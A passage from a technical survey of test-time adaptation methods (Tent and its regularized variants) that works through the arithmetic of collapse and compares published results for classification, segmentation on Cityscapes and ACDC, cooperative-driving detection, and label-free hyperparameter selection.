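A diversity term with a uniform target relies on the classes being about equally common in the data it averages. If a stream has 90 cars for every 10 buses, correct and certain predictions have a loss of −0.325, but mislabeling 40 of the cars as buses with the same certainty lowers the loss to −0.693.

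The harm this does depends on the term's weight w. In the two-class model, an image's push becomes p(1 − p)(z − w z̄). In clear weather, for example, z is 2 for the nine cars in every ten images and −2 for the one bus.

| Weight of the diversity term | Sum of pushes toward car |
|---|---|
| 0 (Tent) | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | −1.29 |

Without a diversity term, the greater number of cars pulls the shift strongly toward car. Giving the term a weight of 1 nearly cancels this pull, so a moderate diversity term can help even though it wrongly assumes balanced classes. A weight of 2 moves the shift toward bus. With a very large weight, the shift settles where the averaged prediction is even, and the probability of car for each car drops from 0.88 to 0.55. Because real cars vary, many would then cross the boundary.

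Giving the diversity regularizer less weight is a sensible response to class imbalance, but the right weight depends on class frequencies that the operator may not know. Rusak and colleagues tested entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling without diversity regularizers. They accept that these regularizers can improve results when properly tuned, but note that tuning the extra settings takes considerably more computation.

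When some classes are missing from the target data, Liang and colleagues drop the diversity term. In one set of tests, the target data contained only 25 of the 65 Office-Home classes, and the entropy loss alone raised accuracy from 62.8% to 76.8%. The target data doesn't always need to include every class, though. Mummadi and colleagues adapted to images from only some of the ImageNet classes, on four corruptions, and still got reasonable accuracy over all classes.

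#### A thousand classes in batches of 64

Small batches can violate the premise even when the stream is balanced. If 64 images belong to 64 different classes and the model labels them all correctly with certainty, the averaged prediction has an entropy of ln 64, or 4.16. The maximum for 1,000 classes is 6.91, so this perfect batch still has a penalty of 2.75 against a uniform target. The model can lower the penalty by giving some probability to the 936 absent classes, but this makes its individual predictions less certain. At a weight of 1, their entropy rises by at least as much as the penalty falls. At a higher weight, the model can lower the total loss by spreading probability to absent classes.

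Repeated classes are also a problem because the loss is slightly lower if the model gives two images of the same class different labels. About 87% of random batches of 64 contain at least one such pair.

A running average helps by pooling batches. With a decay of 0.9, it is about as precise as a plain average over 19 batches, or 1,216 images, which is still barely more than one image per class. A decay of 0.99 would pool about 12,700 images but would react ten times more slowly to a growing skew. The decay also changes the term's effective weight. In Mummadi and colleagues' method, only a tenth of the average comes from the current batch, so the term's gradient is a tenth of what it would be without averaging. This may be why the term only partly protected Tent on contrast.

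### Equal influence for each predicted class

Distribution Shift Bias Reduction, a method for medical images by Nielen and colleagues, keeps Tent's loss but divides each image's entropy by K·P, where K is the number of classes and P is how often the model has been predicting the label it gives that image. The method doesn't require balanced predictions. P is calculated from the current batch when there are few classes, and from a running average with a decay of 0.9 when there are many.

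At hospital 5, where the source model predicted "normal" for 85% of the images, a normal prediction has a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and a tumor prediction a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.15) = 3.33. The two groups have equal total weight, so the larger one no longer has more influence because of its size. The weighting doesn't force the predictions toward an even split, so a clinic with few tumors doesn't automatically get false alarms. But if only 1% of predictions are "tumor", each of them counts 99 times as much as a normal one, and a few mistakes among them can dominate an update.

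The method needs some correct predictions in the smaller group. It would change nothing in the fog example. When fog adds 1.7, the model still gives each label to half the images, so all weights are 1. At 2.4, it labels every image "car", so the weights are equal and don't change the direction of the update. Images in real classes vary more than these identical cars and buses, so the weights can have an effect. Nielen and colleagues report that the method prevented collapse and matched or beat other methods on four medical datasets and ImageNet-C.

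### Estimating the class frequencies

Kang and Guo point out that mutual information is zero whenever all predictions in a batch are identical. In the four-image table, it is 0 both when all predictions are (1, 0) and when all are (0.5, 0.5). The information-maximization loss is therefore also zero for any batch of identical predictions, so it can't resist collapse in this worst case.

Their method for image-text models, CAMA, minimizes

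(mean entropy) + λ KL(p̄ ‖ π),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and π an estimate of the class frequencies. With a uniform π and λ = 1, this is information maximization again. With λ above 1 and identical predictions, the loss has a single minimum, at probabilities proportional to π(c) raised to the power λ/(λ − 1). If π is (0.6, 0.4) and λ is 2, for example, the minimum is at (0.69, 0.31). Every class keeps some probability, so complete collapse is no longer a solution.

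CAMA estimates the target class distribution π from the first few batches, before any update. It uses only the order in which the model ranks the classes. For each image, the top class gets a score of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, scaled to add up to 1. CAMA then averages these scores over images and flattens the result toward uniform to get π. The model's average probabilities would carry over the bias caused by corruption, and using them as the target lowered accuracy sharply.

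The estimate is designed to avoid extreme values. With two classes, the scores before flattening are only 0.67 and 0.33 even if the model ranks car first for every image. This limits the influence of a biased model, but it also understates a real imbalance. If 90% of the images are cars and the model ranks the correct class first for every image, the scores are 0.63 and 0.37.

CAMA sets λ so that the gradients of the two loss terms have equal length on the same early batches, then corrects it for batch size. It keeps both π and λ fixed afterwards, so the target becomes outdated if the stream's class mix changes later. Kang and Guo tested seven image-text models on three corruption benchmarks and found CAMA the most accurate method in 20 of the 21 combinations. It also prevented every collapse they had seen with entropy minimization. Their main tests reset the model at each change of corruption,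 which makes them less demanding than a long stream without resets.

### Limiting confidence instead of enforcing diversity

Some methods make no assumption about class frequencies because they never compare the images in a batch. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, attribute collapse to overconfidence. On ImageNet-C snow, they found that Tent's accuracy rose briefly and then fell until the model collapsed, and that discarding the least certain images didn't prevent this. COME, short for "conservatively minimizing entropy", also lets the model lower its loss by expressing uncertainty.

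It treats exp(z(c)) as a measure of the evidence for class c. With S as the sum over all K classes, each class receives a belief b(c) and the rest becomes an uncertainty u:

b(c) = [exp(z(c)) − 1] / S, and u = K / S.

The class beliefs and the uncertainty u add up to 1, and COME minimizes their joint entropy. For the vehicle classifier's logits of 2, 1 and 0, the beliefs are 0.575, 0.155 and 0, and u is 0.270. A prediction can now reach low entropy by moving everything to u. As written, the formula gives a negative belief to any class with a logit below zero, and the logarithm of that belief is undefined, so an implementation must handle this case.

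A confident source model starts with little uncertainty, so the new loss would mostly raise the probability of its top class. COME therefore also blocks the part of the gradient that would lengthen the logit vector. For example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 form a vector of length 2.24, and no three logits with that length can give a class a softmax probability above 0.89. The limit is looser for images with longer logit vectors, which the model treats as better supported. An image can still exceed its limit, because updates for other images also change its logits.

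COME's assumption that the overall level of the logits reflects evidence is questionable. Adding 1 to all three logits lowers u from 0.270 to 0.099 but leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training depends only on those probabilities, so it gives no direct reason for the assumption to hold. Zhang and colleagues report best-case improvements of 34.5% in accuracy and 15.1% in false positive rate. COME also can't rule out single-class collapse in principle, since the model can give every input in a batch the same label with moderate confidence.

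#### Ranked entropy minimization

Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, compare versions of the same image. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention scores indicate which patches probably contain the object. The method creates the versions by hiding a growing share of these patches. On ImageNet-C, both error and entropy rose as the method hid more of the object.

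Two losses use this order. The consistency loss trains the prediction for a more heavily masked image to match the prediction for a less masked one, which serves as a fixed target. The ranking loss, for each such pair, is

max(0, H(less masked) − H(more masked) + margin),

so the model lowers the entropy of the clearer image only until it is below that of the masked image by the margin. The entropy falls gradually, and predictions must agree with what remains visible of the object.

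Han and colleagues tested the method on a ViT-Base, applying the 15 corruptions one after another at the highest severity without resetting the model between them. The table gives error rates.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | Time on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.2% | 35.4% | 55.8% | – |
| Tent | 23.5% | 32.1% | 51.0% | 8 min 35 s |
| SAR | 26.6% | 26.2% | 45.2% | – |
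| Continual-MAE | 12.6% | 26.4% | 42.5% | 59 min 56 s |
| Ranked entropy minimization | 9.4% | 23.4% | 39.2% | 17 min 21 s |
| Training on the true labels | 6.4% | 16.1% | 35.7% | – |

The method takes twice as long as Tent and closes most of the gap between the source model and one trained on the true labels. It trains only normalization layers and needs no second network.

The evidence that the method prevents collapse comes only from experiments. If a model assigns every image the same label with complete certainty, masked or not, the consistency loss is zero. The ranking loss is then just the margin for each pair, and its gradient vanishes because the entropy can't fall further. A collapsed model would therefore stay collapsed. Han and colleagues saw no collapse on the three benchmarks when they masked the object, but they acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous proof and that some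 images don't follow the assumed order.

### Assumptions and costs of the guards

The studies used different networks, reset rules and baselines, so their accuracies can't be used to rank the regularizers. An operator can still rule out those whose assumptions don't fit the test stream.

| Guard | Main assumption | Cost beyond Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity term on each batch (Liang and colleagues) | classes equally common in every batch, and batches large for the number of classes | negligible computation, one weight to choose |
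| Diversity term on a running average (Mummadi and colleagues) | classes equally common over recent batches, or known frequencies | one stored average, a weight and a decay to choose |
| Equal influence per predicted class (Nielen and colleagues) | rarer predicted classes still contain enough correct predictions | label counts, and a decay when there are many classes |
| CAMA (Kang and Guo) | early batches represent the class mix of the whole stream | a calibration phase with separate gradients, and constants for the estimate |
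| COME (Zhang and colleagues) | the size of the logits reflects the evidence for a prediction | no extra forward pass |
| Ranked entropy minimization (Han and colleagues) | hiding the object makes predictions less certain | a vision transformer, three forward passes per image, about twice the time |

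## Semantic segmentation and object detection

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class such as road, sky or pedestrian to every pixel of an image. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. Both make thousands of predictions per image, so Tent can average its loss over many of them even with one image. Tent's first segmentation results were good, but later tests on stronger models showed small gains or losses. In a 2026 test on a detector, entropy minimization removed nearly all of the detector's accuracy.

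### Entropy over pixels

For a batch of B images, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, the segmentation loss is

L = −[1 / (B·H·W)] Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over all pixels and all classes. A picture in ACDC, a set of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so the loss for one picture averages about two million entropies.

These entropies are far from independent, because neighboring pixels usually show the same object in the same light. If n terms all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

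n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent terms. With a million pixels and a correlation of just 0.01, this is about 100. One image therefore gives a much noisier gradient than its number of pixels suggests, and a second image from another street adds more information than another million pixels from the first.

Having many pixels removes one obstacle to adapting to a single image. In classification, an entropy step on one image pushes the only prediction further toward the class that already leads. In segmentation, the pixels share the scales and shifts, so some pixels can change the labels of others. Suppose 900 pixels of a foggy picture have a probability of 0.7 for bus and 0.3 for car, while 100 others have 0.45 for bus and 0.55 for car. The first group pushes a shared shift toward bus with a total strength of 160, and the second pushes it toward car with a total strength of 5. After enough steps,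 all 1,000 pixels are labeled "bus". This corrects an error if the 100 pixels are part of the bus, but if they show a small car beside it, the car disappears from the prediction.

Large objects have more influence on the entropy loss because they cover more pixels. The usual score for segmentation, the mean intersection over union (IoU), is an average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The IoU of a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

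Suppose 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels show a pedestrian and the rest show road. A model that labels every pixel "road" is right on 99% of them, but its mean IoU is only 49.5% because its IoU for pedestrians is zero. A second model finds 80 of the pedestrian pixels and mislabels 80 road pixels as "pedestrian". It is also right on 99% of pixels, but its mean IoU is 71.7%. Minimizing the average pixel entropy can move the second model toward the first, because most of the pixels are road and their entropy generally falls as the model assigns less probability to "pedestrian".

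A large class's influence on the update also depends on the model's confidence, because nearly certain predictions have small gradients. A road that the model recognizes confidently on a clear day may contribute little despite its size, but in fog, when the model is less certain, road pixels can determine most of the update.

### The original result

Wang and colleagues tested Tent by adapting a model trained on images from the video game GTA to Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken from cars in cities. The model was HRNet-W18, a convolutional network that keeps a high-resolution version of the image throughout.

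| Method | Mean IoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.8% |
| Test-time normalization | 31.4% |
| Tent, offline | 35.8% |
| Tent, ten steps on each image, then a reset | 36.4% |

The offline version gained 7.0 points, 2.6 from new normalization statistics and 4.4 from the entropy steps. The entropy steps thus contributed 63% of the gain, compared with 11% on CIFAR-10-C. Adapting to each image separately scored 0.6 points higher, even though the model was reset between images. The two versions of Tent took different numbers of steps, so this difference doesn't establish that separate adaptation is better. Separate adaptation also takes a lot of computation, because every image needs ten backward passes before its final prediction.

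Normalization statistics from a single image are less of a problem in segmentation than in classification. In a layer that works at an eighth of the original resolution in each direction, one ACDC image provides 32,400 values per channel, compared with 12,544 from 64 images in the first section's example. These values are correlated too, and if most of an image shows road, its statistics mostly describe road.

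*TTN* (Lim, Kim et al., 2023) measured how small batches harm classification, using a WideResNet-40 on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The model's error before adaptation was 18.3%.

| Images per batch | 200 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time normalization | 14.5% | 15.0% | 17.1% | 26.3% | 35.7% | 90.0% |
| Tent | 12.1% | 14.8% | 16.9% | 25.6% | 35.7% | 90.0% |

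With one image per batch, the classification error is 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. This is probably because normalizing over a single image gives each channel the same mean in every image. The classifier averages each channel over all positions before choosing a label, so it loses much of what distinguishes one image from another. A segmentation model labels each position separately, and the differences between positions within an image remain after normalization. Single-image failures in classification therefore don't predict how well segmentation will work.

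TTN mixes the stored statistics with those of the batch, using a separate weight for each channel. With this mixture, Tent's error at one image per batch was 17.9%. Lim, Kim and colleagues report that the mixture also improves segmentation models. But they learn the mixing weights from labeled source data after the original training, so someone with only the finished model can't use the method.

### Later tests on single images

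*Unsupervised Adaptation of Semantic Segmentation Models without Source Data* (2021) reported gains from adapting to single images. For a model trained on GTA, entropy minimization raised the mean IoU on Cityscapes from 37.6% to 38.4% after one step per image and to 40.4% after five. Five steps also raised the Cityscapes score of a model trained on SYNTHIA, another synthetic set of street scenes, from 32.1% to 34.0%. A model trained on synthetic rooms improved from 26.5% to 28.8% on real ones. The paper's own loss, which rewards consistent predictions, did better than entropy minimization for both street-scene models after five steps (42.2% and 36.0%) but slightly worse indoors (28.4%).

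In *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation for Segmentation*, Janouskova, Shor and colleagues (2023) compared six methods, including entropy minimization, under the same conditions. They used DeepLabV2, a convolutional segmentation network, trained on GTA. To choose settings, they took 40 training images, added nine types of corruption at three severities, and allowed at most ten steps per image. On these 1,200 images, updating only the normalization parameters by entropy minimization raised the score by 0.4 points. When they updated all parameters, no setting improved on the source model.

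They introduced a score for single images because the usual mean IoU pools all the pixels of a dataset. For each image, the score averages the IoU over the classes that appear in either the prediction or the true labels, then averages the results over all images. The table gives this score on real photographs.

| Test pictures | No adaptation | Entropy | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 34.4% | 35.1% | 37.1% |
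| ACDC, fog | 32.0% | 33.9% | 35.7% |
| ACDC, night | 13.6% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| ACDC, rain | 33.5% | 35.1% | 37.2% |
| ACDC, snow | 31.5% | 31.9% | 34.2% |

Entropy minimization helped in all five cases, but by less than 2 points. The choice of score can change the conclusion. By the usual mean IoU, entropy minimization lowered the result at night from 15.8% to 15.5%. On Cityscapes, it beat pseudo-labels by mean IoU, 43.4% to 43.3%, but was 2 points behind by the per-image score. Segmentation methods can therefore be compared only on the same kind of score.

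Despite the average gain, the effect also varied between images. On the corrupted training images, entropy minimization worsened predictions for those the model had initially segmented badly, which are the ones that most need adaptation, and it helped more as the initial score rose. For most of the methods, harm also became more common at higher corruption severities.

#### A loss that gives classes equal weight

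The pseudo-label results support the idea that averaging over pixels is part of the problem. Janouskova and colleagues trained the model on its own predicted labels with two losses. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, averages over pixels. The IoU loss is based on the overlap between predictions and labels for each class, so large classes don't outweigh small ones in the same way.

| Updated parameters | Gain with cross-entropy | Gain with IoU loss |
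|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 points | 2.03 points |
| Normalization layers only | 0.42 points | 1.90 points |

The labels came from the same source in both columns, yet the IoU loss produced about five times as large a gain as cross-entropy. The IoU loss also has an advantage over cross-entropy because it is close to the score used for evaluation. This experiment didn't change the entropy loss, so it doesn't show how much Tent would gain from weighting the classes more evenly.

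Giving pixels of rare classes more weight may not work. In *From Question to Exploration*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that reweighting or resampling single pixels didn't help in their tests on driving scenes and could make the results worse, while resampling whole regions helped. They argue that statistics over single pixels are too unstable, which is consistent with the strong correlation between neighboring pixels.

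### Strong segmentation models

Yi, Chen and colleagues found that most methods that work in classification don't carry over to segmentation. Their source model was SegFormer-B5, a segmentation transformer. They tested it on ACDC and on versions of Cityscapes with added fog and rain, usually one image at a time. The table gives the mean IoU.

| Test pictures | No adaptation | New statistics | Tent | Entropy steps with stored statistics |
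|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, fog | 68.2% | 62.0% | 63.3% | 68.1% |
| ACDC, night | 39.5% | 37.3% | 36.5% | 39.4% |
| ACDC, rain | 59.7% | 55.1% | 57.6% | 60.1% |
| ACDC, snow | 57.6% | 52.7% | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| Cityscapes, added fog | 74.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 74.1% |
| Cityscapes, added rain | 66.6% | 65.9% | 66.8% | 66.5% |
| Average | 61.0% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 60.9% |

Two entries here differ from the paper's main table, which appears to contain misprints. The paper's table lists 39.5% for Tent at night, but the average in that table and a later table imply 36.5%. The average in the last column here is calculated from the six results above it, but the paper lists 59.9%.

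These results separate the effects of new statistics and entropy steps, which the original CIFAR-10-C results didn't fully allow. For this model, recomputing the statistics lowered the average by 3.3 points, and entropy steps then recovered only 1.1. With stored statistics, entropy steps changed the average by only 0.1 points. An operator with a similar network should keep the stored statistics, though entropy steps would then have almost no benefit.

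Larger batches didn't solve the problem. Tent's average was 59.0% with four pictures per batch, and it stayed below the source model's in tests with up to ten. Yi, Chen and colleagues conclude that test-time statistics fail to match the true distribution of the test data, based on a comparison with the statistics of a model trained from scratch on the test pictures. This comparison is weak evidence, because channels with the same number in two networks needn't represent the same pattern. The drop in IoU is better evidence that the new statistics don't suit the model.

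In their survey, Maharana and colleagues instead attribute the failure of Tent and test-time normalization on SegFormer to the model's use of layer normalization rather than batch normalization. But if the network had no batch normalization, recomputing the statistics couldn't have changed its score. The standard SegFormer uses layer normalization in its encoder, but its decoder has a batch-normalization layer where it combines the features shortly before the final prediction. Recomputing that layer's statistics can disturb the output without correcting the earlier layers, where the fog or rain first changes the features.

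This may also explain a result from Yi, Chen and colleagues, who replaced a growing share of the pseudo-labels with correct ones. A model that updated other parameters improved steadily, while one that updated only the scales and shifts of batch normalization hardly changed. These parameters can correct little if they are in a single late layer. With pseudo-labels alone, updating only the scales and shifts worked best, probably because it limited the harm from wrong labels.

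Updating the attention layers, which control how much each part of the image influences the others, gave better results. Updating them with the entropy loss raised the average over the six tests to 61.5%, half a point above the source model. Minimizing entropy can therefore still improve a strong segmentation model, but the gain is small and requires updating parameters that Tent does not update.

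#### Whether the original gain held up

Four studies report results that pair GTA with Cityscapes.

| Study | No adaptation | With entropy minimization | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ten steps per image | 28.8% | 36.4% | +7.6 |
| *Unsupervised Adaptation of Semantic Segmentation Models without Source Data*, five steps per image | 37.6% | 40.4% | +2.8 |
| Janouskova and colleagues, settings tuned on corrupted training pictures | 42.9% | 43.4% | +0.5 |
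| Yi, Chen and colleagues, Tent | 68.6% | 67.8% | −0.8 |

The gain shrinks as the source model improves, and becomes a small loss for the strongest one. Starting accuracy may not be the cause, because the studies also differ in network, number of steps and treatment of the batch statistics. Janouskova and colleagues point out that the choice between keeping and updating these statistics can reverse a comparison, and that researchers who tried only one option have published contradictory results. Still, none of the later tests came close to the original gain of 7 points. The original result is evidence that entropy minimization can help a weak model across a large shift, but it is a poor estimate of the effect on a current model.

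### Driving through changing weather

In a common test of online segmentation, a model trained on Cityscapes goes through ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images repeatedly, without a reset. Maharana and colleagues compiled mean IoU results from several earlier publications for ten rounds of this test with SegFormer-B5.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.2% | 40.3% | 59.8% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
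| Test-time normalization | 68.5% | 38.2% | 58.5% | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| Tent | 67.8% | 37.5% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| CoTTA | 71.5% | 42.8% | 62.5% | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| RMT | 72.2% | 43.5% | 63.8% | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Hybrid-TTA | 74.2% | 45.5% | 66.0% | 63.2% | 62.2% |

Tent was worse than the source model in every condition. The length of the stream is probably not the main reason, since Tent averaged 53.1% on the same four conditions when Yi, Chen and colleagues tested it without repeating the conditions. In both sets of results, using new normalization statistics alone lowered the score.

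The better methods use a teacher network to stabilize the labels. Hybrid-TTA (2025) chooses how to update the model for each image and reports running about 20 times faster than comparable methods. It beats the source model by 5.5 points, so this network can adapt to bad weather even though Tent fails.

Part of the teacher methods' advantage may come from averaging predictions over altered copies of each image. Yi, Chen and colleagues tested the effects of the teacher and the averaging on ACDC. The source model scored 56.3%. Training it on its own pseudo-labels reduced this to 42.7%, and adding a teacher brought it back to 55.9%. Averaging over altered copies as well raised the score to 58.4%, but the source model scored higher still with averaging and no training. Where several forward passes per image are practical, averaging is therefore a safer first step than adaptation. CoTTA uses both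 a teacher and averaging, and it took 68 minutes on ACDC, compared with 2.0 for Tent and 1.7 for the source model.

The evidence on long streams conflicts. When Yi, Chen and colleagues ran the four conditions four times in a row, their teacher version declined steadily and finished below Tent, but in the survey's figures CoTTA stays above the source model over ten rounds. CoTTA's random resets may explain some of the difference. According to Janouskova and colleagues, a 2022 study by Volpi and colleagues ran entropy minimization continuously on driving data and found that restarting from the source parameters improved the results considerably. Resets seem to help in segmentation as they do in classification.

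Entropy minimization also made SegFormer's probabilities less reliable, as it did for classifiers. In fog, Tent raised the expected calibration error above the source model's 9.8%.

### Entropy over candidate boxes

A detector typically scores a large, fixed set of candidate boxes, often called anchors, and most of them contain only background. For each candidate, it outputs class scores and several numbers that adjust the box's position and size. If a candidate has a single score s, the estimated probability that it contains an object, its entropy is

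H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

With several classes, the entropy is computed over all the class scores, including background if the detector treats it as a class. A Tent-style loss averages this entropy over a chosen set of candidates.

The first difficulty is choosing which candidate boxes to include in the loss. If it includes all of them, background boxes far outnumber objects. The obvious remedy is to include only candidates above a confidence threshold, but the threshold can determine which way the model moves. For a candidate with score s and logit z = ln[s / (1 − s)], the push on the logit is s(1 − s)z, as in the earlier example of cars and buses. The push is negative when s is below 0.5 and positive when it is above, so the loss moves doubtful candidates toward background and likely ones toward "object".

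Suppose a foggy frame has 20 candidates that score 0.3 and five that score 0.6, and the only trained parameter is a shift added to every logit.

| Threshold | Push from the 20 candidates | Push from the 5 candidates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3.56 | 0.49 | −3.07 |
| 0.5 | not included | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the shift falls. Once the five better candidates drop below 0.5, they also push it downward, and it keeps falling until no candidate is above the threshold. The loss then has nothing to average, so it can't restore the detections. With a threshold of 0.5, nothing opposes the upward push, so the 20 doubtful candidates eventually pass 0.5 too, are included in the loss and move toward full confidence. Neither threshold gives a stable result, although the detector ranks the candidates in the same order throughout.

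Even a stable increase in confidence might not improve average precision (AP), the standard detection metric. AP ranks a detector's boxes by confidence and measures how many are correct as the list gets longer. If adaptation raises every box's confidence without changing the order, AP stays the same, apart from the effect of boxes that cross the cutoff for output. To improve the ranking, adaptation must raise the confidence of correct detections relative to false ones.

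Entropy minimization can also make box positions less accurate. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, but the loss doesn't measure box position, because the position outputs aren't probabilities and so have no entropy in this loss. Updating the scales and shifts in shared layers still changes these outputs, so the model can become more confident in a box while moving it away from the object.

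Detectors process large images, so developers often train them with very few images per processor and freeze the batch normalization statistics. The other weights then adjust to these fixed values. This makes Tent harder to apply, because replacing the statistics at test time runs the network in a way it wasn't trained for, and keeping them gives up the part of Tent that contributes most on many classification benchmarks.

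### A detector in heavy fog

In *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a Tent-style loss on a detector for cooperative driving. Nearby vehicles turn their camera images into feature maps of the scene from above and share these maps. Each vehicle combines the maps it receives with its own, so it can detect objects that its own cameras can't see.

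The main tests used OPV2V, a simulated dataset in which each vehicle has four cameras. The researchers added fog to the other vehicles' images but not to the receiving vehicle's. They minimized the binary entropy of all candidates above a threshold, using Adam with one frame per step, and kept the stored normalization statistics. The table gives AP in the heaviest fog, counting a box as correct at an IoU of at least 0.5.

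| Method | AP |
|---|---|
| No adaptation, no fog | 56.81 |
| No adaptation | 37.25 |
| Ignoring the other vehicles | 38.31 |
| Entropy steps on all scales and shifts | 1.59 |
| Entropy steps only on the network for the other vehicles' pictures | 3.94 |
| New statistics, all vehicles pooled | 40.65 |
| New statistics, receiving vehicle kept at stored values | 51.98 |
| Scales and shifts for the other vehicles trained on true labels | 57.13 |

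Entropy minimization left the detector with almost no correct detections. Both results in the table are for a threshold of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.0001. The twelve runs at this threshold covered three corruptions (fog, motion blur and excessive brightness), two learning rates and two choices of parameters, and all ended with an AP between 0.17 and 4.54. The scores of the low-confidence candidates fell toward zero until none exceeded the threshold.

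The researchers tried a threshold of 0.5 only in fog, where it led to the opposite failure. When they updated all the scales and shifts, the model produced an average of 12,208 candidates per frame with scores above 0.5, and AP was 0.17. Both outcomes match the calculation with 25 candidates.

In the second entropy experiment, AP fell to 3.94 even though the receiving vehicle's part of the network didn't change. The detector combines features from all the vehicles before detecting objects, so damaged features from one vehicle ruined the joint prediction. Detection would have been far better without the other vehicles' features.

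Updating the scales and shifts of the network for the other vehicles' pictures with true labels recovered all the accuracy lost to the fog. These parameters were therefore expressive enough to adapt to the fog. The second entropy experiment made the same kind of update, but the entropy loss moved the parameters in the wrong direction. In SegFormer, by contrast, even true labels helped little when only the batch-normalization parameters changed. The cooperative detector has 75 batch-normalization layers, all in the part that processes the pictures.

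#### New statistics without entropy steps

Wang, Wang and colleagues propose recomputing the statistics separately for the vehicles with fog and leaving the receiving vehicle's statistics unchanged. This raised AP by almost 15 points without a gradient step and added about 2 milliseconds per frame. Pooling all vehicles gained only 3.4 points, because statistics computed from a mixture of clear and foggy features fit neither. Pooling also lowered the receiving vehicle's AP on its own clear images from 38.31 to 32.04.

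When fog affected all the vehicles equally, AP rose from 0.66 without adaptation to 41.74 with pooled statistics and 41.71 with separate ones. Recomputing statistics can thus be very effective for some detectors, as it is in classification, but it can't restore missing content. When a black rectangle covered half of each picture from the other vehicles, both versions lowered AP from 39.92 to about 35.

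Box positions didn't always become more accurate when detection improved. With pooled statistics in fog, AP rose from 37.25 to 40.65 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but fell from 19.04 to 18.08 at a threshold of 0.7. Operators who need accurate positions should also check AP at the stricter threshold.

Another option is to match the features' means and standard deviations to those from clean training images, using gradient steps. In fog, this changed AP by no more than 1.2 points. It avoided the collapse but recovered little, and it needs statistics from the source data.

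#### Limits of the detection evidence

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested entropy minimization with only one random seed, two learning rates and two thresholds, and they don't claim that gradient-based adaptation can't work for detection. A different seed is unlikely to turn an AP of 1.59 into a good result, but other settings might. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, each scale and shift can move by roughly 0.2 over the 2,170 test frames if its gradient keeps the same direction. Resetting these parameters every few frames would prevent such a large change, but the researchers didn't test resets or methods that select reliable inputs.

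The test also differs from the original Tent because it keeps the stored statistics, whereas the original would have started from better predictions. A direct test would combine entropy steps with separate new statistics for each vehicle, starting from an AP of 51.98 instead of 37.25. This might delay the collapse, but the loss would still push the scores of doubtful candidates toward zero.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated scenes with artificial corruption. The researchers also tested new statistics on DAIR-V2X-C, a real dataset that pairs a vehicle with a roadside camera. With heavy fog added to the roadside camera's images, separate statistics raised AP from 1.50 to 5.88. The detector reached only 10.83 on clear images, so this result is weak evidence about a detector good enough to deploy. They didn't report results for entropy minimization on this dataset.

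Even if better settings made the method stable, it could need too much memory for use in a vehicle. The entropy version needed up to 20.2 GB when it updated all the batch-normalization layers, compared with 3.6 GB for the unadapted detector in the same software. Recomputing the statistics needed no extra memory.

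## Setting the learning rate, batch size and stopping rule without labels

Running Tent requires choosing a learning rate, a batch size and when to stop or reset. These choices can determine whether adaptation helps at all. Developers of ordinary classifiers choose the values that give the highest accuracy on labeled validation data, but Tent's users have no labels for the new data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark of ten adaptation methods, in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*. Tent's accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7% across the learning rates and numbers of steps they tried.

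Many researchers reuse published settings. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of electrical activity in the brain, uses one fixed setting per method because tuning on each dataset would leak information about the target labels. However, settings designed for photographs may not suit brain recordings. Tent also has no single default. The EEG benchmark runs it with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, whereas Wang and colleagues used 0.00025 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam.

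### Scores that need no target labels

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested whether other scores can replace target labels when choosing settings. They compared seven methods on five datasets. For Tent, they combined four learning rates, from 0.0000156 to 0.001, with a momentum of 0 or 0.9, and ran each of the eight settings three times. A steady gradient moves the parameters ten times as far with a momentum of 0.9 as with 0, so the strongest setting takes steps about 640 times as large as the weakest.

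The table gives Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, with the 15 corruptions in sequence at the highest severity. The source model's accuracy was 53.55%. The main experiments used batches of 10 images.

| How the setting was chosen | 10 images per batch | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of all test images | 60.16% | 65.62% | 66.91% | 67.59% |
| Labels of 100 test images | 59.17% | 64.47% | 66.66% | 67.06% |
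| Accuracy on source data after adaptation | 59.93% | 64.90% | 66.04% | 66.99% |
| Best setting on ImageNet-C | 59.56% | 65.22% | 65.70% | 65.52% |
| Agreement between altered copies of an image | 59.56% | 65.43% | 66.54% | 66.10% |
| Clustering of the features | 40.78% | 25.94% | 63.83% | 64.40% |
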